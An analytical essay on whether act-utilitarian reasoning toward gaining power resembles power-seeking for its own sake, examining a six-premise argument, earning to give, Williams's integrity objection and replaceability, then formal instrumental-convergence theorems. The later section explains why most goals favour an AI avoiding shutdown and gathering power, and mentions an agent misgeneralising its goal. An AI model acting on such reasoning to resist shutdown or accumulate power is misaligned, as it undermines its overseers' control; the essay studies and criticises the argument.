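# Naive act-utilitarian reasoning toward power, and why it resembles power-seeking for its own sake

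## What act utilitarianism asks, and when its use is naive

Act utilitarianism is the moral theory on which an act is right if and only if no available alternative would produce more total well-being. Someone who accepts it and wants to do as much good as possible may notice that a rich and influential person can help far more people than a poor and obscure one, and conclude that she ought to become rich and influential before doing anything else. If she follows this plan for many years, her life will look much like that of someone who simply wants power. Critics charge that the same reasoning excuses lying and harm along the way. Utilitarians have mostly answered that it applies their theory naively. Whether that answer succeeds depends on what the theory requires and what "naive" means.

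### The theory and its sources

*Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook co-written by the philosopher Richard Y. Chappell, defines utilitarian theories by four claims. Consequentialism is the claim that only the value of outcomes ultimately matters. Welfarism is the claim that an outcome's value depends wholly on the well-being of the individuals in it. Impartiality means that a given amount of well-being counts equally whoever has it, and aggregationism means that an outcome's value is the sum of the value of the lives in it. An act utilitarian judges each act by whether it produces the best outcome. A rule utilitarian asks which system of rules would produce the best outcome if people generally accepted it, and counts an act as right if that system would permit it.

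*Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) illustrates the test with an agent who can do any of seven things. We imagine the whole world that would follow from each act, add up the well-being in it over its entire duration, and rank the seven worlds by their totals. If one world comes first, the agent must do the act that leads to it. If several tie for first, any act that leads to one of them is right, and the rest are wrong.

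The agent therefore has to do the best that her present options allow, even if a better world is possible in principle. But what she does today partly determines what she will be able to do in ten years, and the effects of those later acts are part of the worlds she is ranking now. The case for gathering power starts from the fact that an act that benefits nobody this year can still rank highest because of what it makes possible later.

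The sum includes the well-being of every being that can fare well or badly, at any place and time. Eggleston remarks that the moral value of acts from Plato's day is still changing, because students still enjoy his dialogues or suffer through them. Whether an act was criminal, disloyal or selfishly motivated matters only as a sign of how it affects well-being. The number of people who benefit doesn't matter in itself either, despite the slogan about the greatest happiness for the greatest number. If a measure gives ninety people one unit of well-being each and takes twenty units from each of ten others, it benefits a large majority but lowers the total by 110 units, so an act utilitarian rejects it if doing nothing is an option.

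The theory has three classic sources. Jeremy Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), based the standard of right and wrong on pain and pleasure, mankind's "two sovereign masters". John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), held that actions are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), argued that from the point of view of the universe one person's good is no more important than another's. These sources fit the modern definition only loosely. Bentham and Mill both wrote of the tendency of actions, a softer standard than strict maximisation. Eggleston traces the label "act-utilitarianism" only to 1959, when philosophers had begun to treat rule utilitarianism as a separate option.

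### Expected value

Nobody can foresee everything that an act will cause, so an agent who wants to follow the theory needs some way to handle uncertainty. The usual one is expected value: take each possible outcome of an act, multiply its value by its probability, and add the products. In symbols, for an act with outcomes worth v₁, v₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

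As a working rule, act utilitarianism means choosing the act with the highest expected sum of well-being, counting everyone equally. *Types of Utilitarianism* gives the example of choosing between a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 50% chance of saving 150. The first option has an expected value of 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 lives and the second 0.50 × 150 = 75, so the first is the right choice under this rule, even though it has a 90% chance of saving nobody.

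This rule and the definition can lead to different verdicts. The same chapter describes a doctor who treats a patient's chronic runny nose with a drug that has a 1% chance of curing her and a 99% chance of killing her. The patient takes it and recovers. The doctor did the best thing, judging by what happened, but he was appallingly reckless given what he had reason to expect. According to the chapter, these verdicts don't really conflict, because one is about which act was in fact best and the other is about which choice was rational on the evidence.

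A related gap, between an act's expected value and an agent's estimate of it, causes more trouble in practice. Expected value, in the sense that matters here, depends on the probabilities that the evidence supports. If the agent has overlooked half the ways a plan can fail, her estimate may be large and precise but have little to do with the plan's expected value.

### Power as a means

Philosophers distinguish final value, which a thing has for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has as a means to something else. For utilitarians, well-being has final value, and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* explains, other things are valuable because they tend to produce well-being or reduce its opposite. Vaccines and money, for example, have instrumental value.

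Resources are means that are useful for many goals, such as money, staff, information and office. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including by controlling other people. People who have one usually have the other, but not always. A party chairman with a modest salary may decide who sits in parliament, while an heir whose trustees control every payment can do little with a fortune. Unlike many other useful things, power consists partly in what other people will do when told, so one person's gain can be another's loss of control.

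On the utilitarian account, power has no final value. A fortune that never improves anyone's life has no value, and one that makes lives worse has negative value. This depends on welfarism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* notes that some consequentialists, following Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, want to maximise a combination of happiness and capabilities, and regard a disability as bad even if it causes no pain. On their view, being able to do things has some value in itself, but this is true of everyone's abilities and gives nobody a reason to value her own power above other people's. Someone who seeks power for its own sake, by contrast, would want it even if it served no other end.

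### A standard of rightness and a way of deciding

By the 1960s critics had raised several objections to act utilitarianism, all about what happens when people try to apply it. Bales (1971) replied in *Act-utilitarianism* that these objections fail because they confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do. Philosophers now call the first a criterion of rightness and the second a decision procedure. Bales (1973) went through the objections in detail in a Polish article, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*

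The mildest objection is that calculation takes time. A bystander who stops to weigh the merits of rescuing a drowning man has in effect decided to let him drown. A more ambitious objection is that calculation leads to an infinite regress. An agent choosing between A and B must calculate, but calculating is itself an act, C, that she could do or not do. She must therefore weigh C against A and B, but that weighing is another act, D, and so on without end. The last objection comes from the philosopher Richard Brandt, who imagined a Frenchman living in wartime England. The government has asked residents to save gas and electricity by heating their rooms to no more than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. The Frenchman reasons that nearly all the English will comply, that his own extra fuel cannot affect the war, and that he would be much more comfortable at 70 degrees. He concludes that he ought to turn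 up the heat, but if everyone reasoned as he does, the war would be lost.

Bales answered that the right acts could still be the ones with the best consequences, even if these objections show that estimating and comparing consequences is a hopeless way to make decisions. Accepting that criterion does not commit anyone in advance to any particular decision procedure. People trapped in a burning building would die if they stopped to work out the physics of a jump from the window, but nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are false or useless. Similarly, people could use a true criterion to know what to look for and to measure how well their rules of thumb perform.

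Bales's distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure defends act utilitarianism against objections to how people reason, but not against objections to which acts the theory makes right. He granted that if the criterion itself made it right for the Frenchman to keep his room warm, Brandt would have found a serious flaw in act utilitarianism that no change of procedure could fix. The objections to seeking power include both kinds.

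The classic utilitarians anticipated this point. Bentham did not expect people to run his calculation before every moral judgment, Mill thought it a misunderstanding to suppose that they should fix their minds on society at large, and Sidgwick wrote that the end which supplies the criterion need not always be the end "at which we consciously aim". *Types of Utilitarianism* goes further and says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has ever defended using the theory as both criterion and everyday procedure. That seems slightly too strong, because J. J. C. Smart, the leading act utilitarian of the 1960s, wrote (in a passage Bales quotes) that he meant the theory to supply a method of deciding what to do. But even Smart did not advocate constant calculation, and he recommended rules of thumb wherever time is short or further thought would not be worthwhile.

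Eggleston says the ideal decision procedure for any given person is whichever would lead to the most well-being if that person had it and used it. For most people he thinks this is probably some version of common-sense morality, held sincerely enough that they would feel guilty about breaking a promise even for a good cause. Brad Hooker writes in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that recommending a procedure full of rules while denying rules any part in what makes acts right "can be problematic". He is a rule consequentialist, and his own theory uses rules both to guide decisions and to determine which acts are right.

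For Eggleston, whether to calculate is an empirical question, and the answer may vary with the person and the choice. The textbook's example of pointless calculation is choosing a breakfast cereal, where little is at stake and the time is better spent on something else. But people rarely choose what to do with the next twenty years, and when they do, the stakes are high and they have months to think. A utilitarian who works through the likely consequences of several careers isn't being foolish, so "naive" has to mean something narrower than "calculating".

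Here, a naive act utilitarian is someone who decides case by case from the direct and visible effects of an act, trusts the resulting estimate, and leaves out error, precedent and lost trust. Suppose a politician can win funding for a set of clinics by breaking her word to an ally. She counts the patients the clinics will treat, weighs them against his annoyance, and breaks her word. She has not asked how often such forecasts of hers come true, how her example will affect whether her colleagues keep their own promises, or whether anyone will bargain with her again. All of these affect how much well-being there will be, so the criterion of rightness includes them. Her omission comes from her way of deciding, which act utilitarianism does not require. A prudent utilitarian, who accepts the same criterion, would normally keep the promise because she expects that to turn out better.

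### Two careers

Imagine two people, Ruth and Conrad, who leave university in the same year. Each founds a company, sells it, buys a share in a newspaper, cultivates party donors and wins a seat in parliament. After twenty years each has a large fortune and a ministry, and so far has used them mostly to gain more money and power. Ruth has done this because she believes that a minister with a fortune can relieve more suffering than a nurse or a doctor who gives away half her salary. Conrad likes being obeyed, and would want the ministry even if he could accomplish nothing with it. Power has instrumental value for Ruth and final value for Conrad, but they could have done exactly the same things for those twenty years.

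Act utilitarianism does not distinguish Ruth's acts from Conrad's by motive. *Motive Utilitarianism* (Adams 1976) quotes Bentham as holding that motives are good or bad only because of their effects. If the two careers had the same results and the same alternatives, Ruth's acts were no more right than Conrad's. A utilitarian may still ask which of the two motives tends to do more good over a lifetime. Some utilitarians, whom *Types of Utilitarianism* calls hybrid, would add that Ruth's aim deserves admiration regardless of its results.

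We still need to explain why someone who cares about everybody's well-being and someone who loves power could both have reason to spend twenty years in the same way. Part of the explanation may be that power is useful for almost any goal, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Part may also lie in Ruth's premises, and in whether they ever give her a reason to stop gathering and begin to give. It is also unclear how her colleagues could tell her from Conrad, whether she could be sure of the difference herself after so long, and what it is permissible for her to do to other people in the meantime. Nothing so far shows that she reasoned well when she set out.

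## The argument for acquiring power, premise by premise

When Ruth decided to spend twenty years gathering money and office before she relieved anyone's suffering, she relied on six premises:

1. I ought to do whatever produces the most good in expectation.
2. With more power and resources, I can do more good.
3. Because everyone's good counts, I never have enough power merely because I have enough for myself.
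4. Any harm I do on the way is a cost to weigh against the benefits, and I may not exclude any kind of act in advance.
5. If I do not take a powerful position, someone worse will.
6. I will use my power well.

She concluded that she ought to acquire power, and to use harmful means whenever the expected benefits are greater than the harm.

Premises 1 and 4 come from act utilitarianism. Premise 1 is the theory's working rule for choices under uncertainty, and premise 4 follows from judging acts only by total well-being. Premises 2, 5 and 6 are empirical claims about what powerful people can do, who else would hold the position, and how Ruth will behave once she has it. Two utilitarians could disagree about all three without disagreeing about ethics. Premise 3 is partly moral and partly empirical. Because the theory is impartial, Ruth's own needs don't limit how much power she has reason to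 want, but she has reason to want more only while it would let her help people.

### What the argument loses without each premise

Someone who rejects premise 1 can still think that power would let her do good and that this is a reason, though not an obligation, to seek it. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this weaker kind of argument in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He asks which careers a person has most altruistic reason to choose, and makes no claim about what anyone is obliged to do.

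Without premise 2, Ruth would have no reason to start. The premise is plausible for most goals, and some formal theorems about power support it. MacAskill gives two reasons why money is useful to an altruist. First, a donor can choose the best cause, while an employee has to work on whatever her employer does. This choice can make a large difference. He cites an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries produce sixty times as much benefit as the median one for the same resources. Second, if a donor learns in thirty years that some other cause matters more, she can redirect her gifts far more easily than a poverty worker can move into green technology.

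If Ruth gave up premise 3, she would still seek power, but she could stop once she had enough. A person who wants money to house her family has enough once she has bought the house. But Ruth is trying to help everyone, and her second million can do as much for strangers as her first.

If she gave up premise 4, she could still seek power by honest means. Bernard Williams attacked this premise in *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), where he criticises the act utilitarianism that J. J. C. Smart defends. Williams describes a man who finds certain acts unthinkable. They don't occur to him as options, and he would think it dishonourable to consider them. A utilitarian finds no act unthinkable, and will even compare "massacring seven million, and massacring seven million and one". Williams also points out that a critic of utilitarianism need not believe in absolute prohibitions.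 Such a critic can hold that people should sometimes keep a promise even when breaking it would lead to a better outcome, and still accept that preventing a terrible enough outcome would justify breaking it.

Critics of harmful careers usually object to premise 4, not to the arithmetic. In a post on a Harvard health-law blog, MacAskill (2013) defended corporate law as a way to earn money for charity. He assumed his critics did not think a lawyer who gave away much of her salary would do more harm than good overall, but thought she should not do the harm.

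If premise 5 is false, Ruth must count in full whatever harm her position involves. Her argument can still succeed if the benefits are larger.

If premise 6 is false, the argument fails even if the other five premises are true. Premise 2 is about what Ruth could do with power, and she needs premise 6 to infer that she will do it. Premise 5 also depends on premise 6, because a rival is "worse" only compared with how Ruth would behave.

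### A graduate's choice

MacAskill imagines Sophie, a graduate with two job offers. She can work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world on $50,000 a year, or take a lucrative job on $150,000 and give $100,000 of it to the best charities she knows. The second plan is an example of earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Her donations could pay two doctors like her, and she would still have $50,000 to live on. MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate could fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good she would have done in the charity job would happen without her. On these figures, which he considers conservative, she does 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times as much good by giving.

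Suppose that Sophie gives to charities no better than the one that offered her a job, and that the lucrative job does some harm. The figures are invented. As a charity doctor she would do 100 units of good a year, but someone else would do 50 if she turned the post down, so she adds only 50. In the lucrative job she pays for two doctors, who together do 200 units of good. The job also does 60 units of harm, but half of that would happen if someone else took it, so she adds 30. The lucrative career therefore adds 170 units of good on balance, compared with 50 for the charity job. The table changes one assumption at a time to show what this result depends on.

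| What changes | Charity post | Lucrative career | When the charity post is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 170 | – |
| Nobody else would take the charity post | 100 | 170 | Not on this change alone |
| None of the career's harm would happen without Sophie | 50 | 140 | Not on this change alone |
| The career does more harm | 50 | 200 minus half the harm | If the harm exceeds 300 units |
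| Sophie's gifts do less good | 50 | Value of the gifts minus 30 | If the gifts do less than 80 units of good |

It makes little difference here whether someone else would replace Sophie. Even if nobody would replace her in either job, the lucrative career comes out ahead, 140 to 100. The harm would have to be five times as large to change the answer.

The value of her gifts is the weaker point, because it could fall by 60% in several ways. She might earn less than she hoped, keep more of her income than planned, or choose bad charities. Suppose she gives as planned with probability q and otherwise gives nothing. The lucrative career is then worth 200q − 30, which beats the charity post only if q is above 0.4. If nobody would replace her in either job, q has to be above 0.8.

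Larger stakes remove the need for such confidence if the worst thing Sophie can do with the money is keep it. With MacAskill's tenfold advantage, the gifts would do 2,000 units of good, and q would only have to exceed 0.04. But a minister who turns out badly can start a war or protect a corrupt police force. Suppose Ruth would do as much harm by misusing power as she would do good by using it well. With 200 units at stake, the career is worth 200q − 200(1 − q) − 80, so q has to exceed 0.7. With 2,000 at stake, q has to exceed 0.52. The threshold stays above one half however large the stakes become, so on this assumption Ruth can't settle doubts about her future conduct by pointing to how much good she might do.

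### Williams's chemist

Williams's best-known example is about someone who could reason from premise 5. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such warfare. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on whether or not George joins it. He adds that if George refuses, the job will certainly go to another chemist, who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously.

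Williams thinks a utilitarian would tell George to accept the job, and would find the answer obvious, because of what Williams calls negative responsibility. If all that matters is which states of affairs come about, then I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do myself. If George refuses, the rival's more dangerous research is a consequence of his refusal, and he has to count it just as he would count his own research.

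In a companion case, Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Williams believes the utilitarian is probably right about Jim and wrong about George, but he mainly objects to how a utilitarian reaches both answers. Some of people's projects are commitments around which they have built their lives. A utilitarian has to regard even his deepest commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, and drop it whenever other people's projects mean that doing so would increase the total. He becomes "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the best available output. Williams calls this an attack on the utilitarian's integrity, by which he means the connection between a person's convictions and what he does.

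The same complaint applies to premise 5 when Ruth is seeking office, because what she may do then depends on her most ruthless rival. If she may bribe delegates to keep out a man who would cut hospital budgets, she may presumably forge ballots to keep out one who would close the hospitals. Her opposition to bribery and forgery would matter only as a feeling to weigh against the patients' interests.

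One utilitarian reply is that such feelings do count, and George's misery in the laboratory might make taking the job the worse choice. Williams answers that if taking the job is otherwise the best thing to do, George's guilt is irrational from a utilitarian point of view, and he should give it little or no weight. George would also stop regarding his opposition to these weapons as a conviction once he regarded it as an unpleasant experience to be managed.

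A better reply is that doing the most good can itself be someone's deepest commitment. Ruth's decisions would then express her convictions, even when they depend on what her rivals do. Williams answers that the project of satisfying people's projects would be empty if nobody had any others. That is true, but it only shows that some people must have other projects, and Ruth could organise her whole life around helping them. The integrity objection is therefore strongest for people like George, whose commitments conflict with the calculation, and weaker for the agent who most wants to follow it.

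Utilitarians can also point out that any plausible morality sometimes requires people to set their projects aside when lives are at stake. Williams accepted something like this in Jim's case. So he and the utilitarians disagree about which sacrifices morality can demand and how a person should think about them.

The facts of George's case are easier to question. Williams admits that such examples can arbitrarily restrict the alternatives. A man who wants George to take the job tells him what will "certainly" happen, and George doesn't consider campaigning against the laboratory. Williams also dismisses the worry that George would set a bad example, because George is too obscure for anyone to follow him. But he says this effect depends on how public the act is and on the agent's status, so it would be much larger for a minister. As Ruth rises, it becomes less reasonable for her to treat her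 choices as George could treat his.

### Replaceability

MacAskill gives the most careful defence of reasoning from what others would do in one's place. If Sophie, a doctor, saves ten lives a week at a charity, and a slightly less able doctor would have saved nine in her place, she makes a difference of one life a week. She would be much harder to replace if she took a lucrative job and donated her earnings, because whoever took that job instead would probably give away very little.

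MacAskill then applies the idea to careers that do harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. If she refused the job, someone else would take it, and the company would emit at least as much carbon dioxide. Nobody is worse off because she accepted, and the people her donations help are better off. He compares this with Jim's case, where the man Jim shoots would have died anyway.

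Other jobs change who suffers. A trader who speculates on wheat may hurt different poor people from those her replacement would have hurt, so she can't claim that all her victims would have suffered anyway. MacAskill argues that the job may still be preferable if she foresees the harm without intending it and does enough good with the money. He compares her to a commander who bombs a munitions factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians nearby will die. He thinks the good has to exceed the harm by a wide margin, and doubts that it would be right to cause 100 civilian deaths to save 101 other civilians. He also excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as contract killing and child trafficking.

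When a trader raises food prices, the harm is a side effect, since he would gladly earn the same money without it. But if Ruth deceives her backers or ruins a rival with false accusations, those harms are her means of getting power. MacAskill contrasts his permitted cases with a surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five, and Ruth's methods look more like the surgeon's. His defence therefore supports a weaker conclusion than hers. To justify harm as a means, she has to rely on premise 4, the premise her critics reject.

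On integrity, MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but says most graduates are in a different position. Some have no deep commitment against working in finance or oil. Others have one that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner, for example, may loathe oil companies because they damage the climate, without seeing that an engineer's salary could pay for more climate work than she could do herself. MacAskill cites Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at a capitalist family firm but kept it to support Karl Marx's work, and whom few would accuse of lacking integrity.

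Engels's example shows that a person can work for an institution he opposes and remain true to his convictions, but the claim that refusing such work is a mistake is less convincing in general. It assumes that the campaigner is committed to reducing emissions, no matter who reduces them. George may instead be committed to having no part in making such weapons. If so, he isn't mistaken about his commitment when he refuses to help make them, even if fewer would be made with his help.

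The empirical side of the defence has fared worse. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the simple comparison between a worker and her replacement, because the replacement leaves another job open, which someone else fills, and so on. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that Todd and MacAskill founded, apologised for its misleadingly simple account of replaceability, which it had used as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs.

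The argument from replaceability shows only that a worker's true impact is smaller than it looks, and nobody knows by how much. If it is half as large, then "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". An employer who can't find a suitable second candidate may leave the post empty. The best candidate is likely to do the job better than the next one would, and critics may add that in a harmful job this could mean doing more harm. 80,000 Hours also warned that doing harm could damage the worker's character and reputation, or encourage others to follow her. Two years later, in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, MacAskill (2017) argued that people are nearly always wrong to choose work that does serious harm directly, even when the good it makes possible looks larger. 80,000 Hours's examples of potentially harmful work include a case close to Ruth's, in which someone joins a political campaign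 to gain useful connections, despite thinking the campaign might be harmful.

A further problem arises even if premise 5 is factually correct. Suppose two equally unscrupulous officers are competing to run a police force, and either would fabricate evidence. Whoever gets the post can truthfully say that the other would have done the same. Judged by the difference each makes, neither does anything wrong, yet innocent people go to prison because both were willing to fabricate evidence. Venkatesh, in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, calls this the problem of pre-emption and sees in it a tension between two utilitarian aims, making a difference and achieving the best outcome. He defends utilitarianism by giving it a collectivist form, which also considers what people do as a group, but this defense isn't available to an agent who considers only the difference she makes herself.

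### Whether she will use it well

Ruth can investigate premise 5. She can ask who else is standing for the office and look at their records, and a graduate can follow 80,000 Hours' suggestion and ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her. Nobody can supply similar evidence for premise 6, because Ruth has to predict how she will behave in twenty years, when she has far more money, different friends and subordinates who want to please her. Her good intentions are some evidence, but people who later misuse power may have had good intentions too. If she overestimates her judgment, she will probably also overestimate it when she checks this premise.

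MacAskill considers three ways in which earning to give could go wrong. The worker might burn out in a job she hates. She might never get the lucrative job, perhaps because employers want a ruthlessness that altruists lack. Or wealthy colleagues might change her values, so that she stays in the profession and keeps the money. He answers that if these were the only reasons to prefer charity work, charity work would be preferable merely because some young people have weak wills. This reply is little comfort to someone who reasons from premise 1, because a gift she fails to make through weakness of will helps nobody. MacAskill accepts that these risks lower the expected value of the donations, and he suggests precautions. She could join a community of like-minded people, announce her plans so widely that abandoning them would be embarrassing, or sign a legally binding deed to give. She could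 also try the career for a year or two to see how it goes.

These precautions work better for a salary than for power. A deed can commit Sophie to donating two-thirds of her income, and anyone can check whether she has paid. Ruth can't draw up a deed that commits her to governing well, because nobody knows yet which decisions she will face. She also wanted power partly so that she could respond to whatever she learned later, and the more tightly she binds herself, the less she can do that. She would also learn little from a two-year trial about how twenty years in power would affect her.

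Earning to give also allows a regular check that Ruth's plan lacks. Every December, Sophie and her friends can look at her bank statements and see whether she is still giving. If she gives less each year, she has a warning while most of her career is still ahead of her. Ruth intends to give nothing until she is powerful, so twenty years without a gift will be consistent with her plan.

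## Why power serves almost any goal, and what the theorems leave open

Ruth's second premise, that more power would let her do more good, is a special case of instrumental convergence. If power is useful for almost any goal, Ruth did not need utilitarianism to have a reason to want a ministry. Someone who hoped to restore cathedrals or abolish income tax would have had much the same reason.

The claim that power serves almost any goal comes from research on artificial agents. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligent machines with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. In Bostrom's definition, which Tarsney (2025) quotes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, attaining one of these intermediate goals "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in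 many situations. The usual examples are staying alive, keeping one's final goals intact, and acquiring resources, information and intelligence. Omohundro and Bostrom wrote little about power itself. Later writers used "power" as the general term for these intermediate goals, since an agent that survives, gains resources or learns more can usually bring about more than it could before.

These authors were worried about machines, but their reasoning applies to anyone who has goals and chooses effective ways to achieve them. The later theorems are about agents that maximise the expected value of something. Ruth tries to maximise expected well-being, so she fits that description better than most people do.

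### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which they revised and published in 2021. They use Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an agent moving through a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, and her current state and action determine how likely each state is to come next. A reward function assigns every state a number for how much she wants to be there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the largest possible expected total reward. Turner and colleagues allow for impatience by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

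They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, on average, across many goals she might have:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward she can expect if she starts in state s. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s already, because she has no control over where she starts. The fraction in front converts the total into a typical reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state for ever has a power of 1/2, the average reward of that state. If she can choose between two states and stay in the one she prefers, her power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

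An agent with more options has more power on this definition, but some goals are better served by a choice that leaves her fewer options. Suppose a graduate can settle for good in Athens, or take a train north and then settle in either Berlin or Copenhagen. She cares only about where she ends up, and one city is worth 10 to her, another 4 and the third 1. There are six ways to assign these values to the three cities. In two of them Athens is worth 10, and she should settle there. In the other four she should take the train. Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" in the same sense. They take any reward function, list every way to redistribute its rewards among the states, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action.

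The general proof works by swapping values between outcomes. If Athens is best on some set of values, then exchanging the values of Athens and Berlin gives a set on which the train is better. Each set that favours Athens has its own partner, so the sets that favour Athens can't outnumber those that favour the train. Much the same argument works whenever the paths open after one action include a copy of the paths open after another. A looser condition is enough for an agent who cares only about her long-run average reward, and she will tend to head for the larger collection of places where she could stay. A machine that its owners switch off remains in one state for ever, so most reward functions favour avoiding being switched off. Similarly, most reward functions in Pac-Man favour dodging the ghosts, although most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

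Turner and colleagues also show that seeking power can be a detour. Suppose one road leads to three destinations, while another leads to only two of them but gets there sooner. The first road gives more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But for a patient agent with random goals, it is the better road only a third of the time, when her favorite destination is the one the shorter road misses. Ruth's position may be similar. If the best thing she could ever do is run a clinic, and she could open one now, ten years in party politics would give her more options but delay the clinic.

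The definition also credits agents with abilities they can't use. Some series of choices would lead almost anyone to a winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that they have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a second measure, which depends on the best policy the agent knows. For example, an agent choosing a room might be in a building with two open rooms, or in one with three rooms, two of which open only with codes she would need centuries to guess. The second building gives her more power on the original definition but less on the revised one. A ministry may be like the second building for someone who has never run one. Premise 2 is about what Ruth can do, so she should use the revised measure and count only the options she would know how to find.

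The theorems have other limits, most of which Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that the agent can observe the whole state of a finite world and acts optimally, which real agents rarely do. They count every redistribution of rewards equally, though some goals are much more common than others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but they don't prove it, and they have no formal account of when one agent's search for power leaves others with less.

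A machine may also fail to learn the goal its trainers reward. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) mentions an artificial agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. A theorem about which policy earns the most reward would not have predicted this. Ruth has chosen her goal, so she does not have this problem at the start, though she too could end up pursuing a means, such as power, instead of her goal.

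### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney wanted a more general result that doesn't require an agent's goal to be a sum of rewards collected step by step. He represents a choice as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points in the tree, chance determines it at others, and every path ends in a final outcome. A strategy specifies what she will do at each point where she has a choice. Once she has settled on a strategy, only chance affects the outcome, so each strategy gives her a lottery, which assigns a probability to each final outcome. Tarsney treats her power at any point in the tree as the range of lotteries available to her there. He assumes that she maximises expected utility, where utility measures how much she values each outcome.

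To find out what most goals favour, he imagines an agent with randomly generated goals that meet three conditions. No outcome is more likely than any other to be the one she values most, every range of preferences has some chance of being hers, and she isn't indifferent among all the outcomes.

Suppose a town can fund only one of three projects, a clinic, a school or a road, and draw a triangle with one project at each corner. Each point in the triangle represents a lottery over the projects. At a corner, that project is certain, and at the centre each project has a one-in-three chance. An ordinary councillor can raise any one project's chance to 50%, which leaves 25% for each of the others. She can also choose among these three strategies at random, so the lotteries she can bring about fill a small triangle around the centre.

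The council's leader can raise any project to 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. Her options fill a larger triangle, with the councillor's triangle in its interior. Tarsney's Proposition 2 is that an agent choosing between two such positions will choose the one with the larger set of options, unless she is indifferent among all the outcomes. This is because the leader can take whichever lottery she liked best as a councillor and move a little probability from an outcome she likes less to one she likes more. If she values the clinic at 1, the school at 0.4 and the road at 0, becoming leader raises her best expected utility from 0.6 to 0.84.

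The head of the health committee has all the councillor's options and can also raise the clinic to 80%. Her set of options includes the councillor's but doesn't surround it, which is the case Proposition 1 covers. She can't do worse than the councillor, because she can always do whatever the councillor would have done, and for some goals she can do better. But if she cares only about the school, the extra option is useless to her. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely, but not certain, to choose the committee post over the ordinary seat.

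These results also imply that agents may take risks to gain power. Suppose the councillor who values the clinic at 1 can stand for leader, but if she loses, her opponents will build the road. If her probability of losing is p, standing is worth 0.84 × (1 − p), which is more than 0.6 when p is below about 29%. By Proposition 2, anyone who prefers some outcomes to others would accept at least a small risk of this kind.

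Tarsney argues that his results also cover several other goals on the usual list. An agent who stays alive and does nothing could normally bring about whatever would have happened if she had died, so she loses no options by surviving. She loses none by accepting free information either, because she can ignore it. The case for money is looser, since it assumes that money helps with every end.

J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), whom Tarsney quotes, objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, of course you have reason to want it. Tarsney accepts that his first two proofs are elementary, but he thinks the results are informative because they apply to things as different as survival and information. He also admits that real choices rarely fit either proposition exactly, because almost every option closes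 off something that another would leave open. The leader of the council, for example, may no longer be able to spend her evenings at home.

### A veto or a promotion

When neither set of lotteries contains the other, it may be impossible to say which position gives more power. Suppose one post would let Ruth veto any one of the three projects, after which the town would toss a coin between the other two. Another post would let her raise any one project's chance to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. If she values the clinic and the school equally and the road not at all, she should take the post with the veto, which gives her an expected utility of 1 rather than 0.8. If she values only the clinic, she should take the other post, which gives her 0.6 rather than 0.5.

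Someone who didn't know Ruth's goals could not say which post she was more likely to choose. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows more generally that no ranking of every possible situation by power reliably predicts what agents with random goals will choose. We first need to know something about their goals, such as whether they are easy or hard to please.

An act utilitarian's goal is known, so she can compare the two posts directly. The advice to get power first doesn't help her choose between them, because the answer depends on where she thinks the most well-being can be gained. She should look for vetoes if preventing a few disasters matters most, or for ways to promote a few great successes if those matter most.

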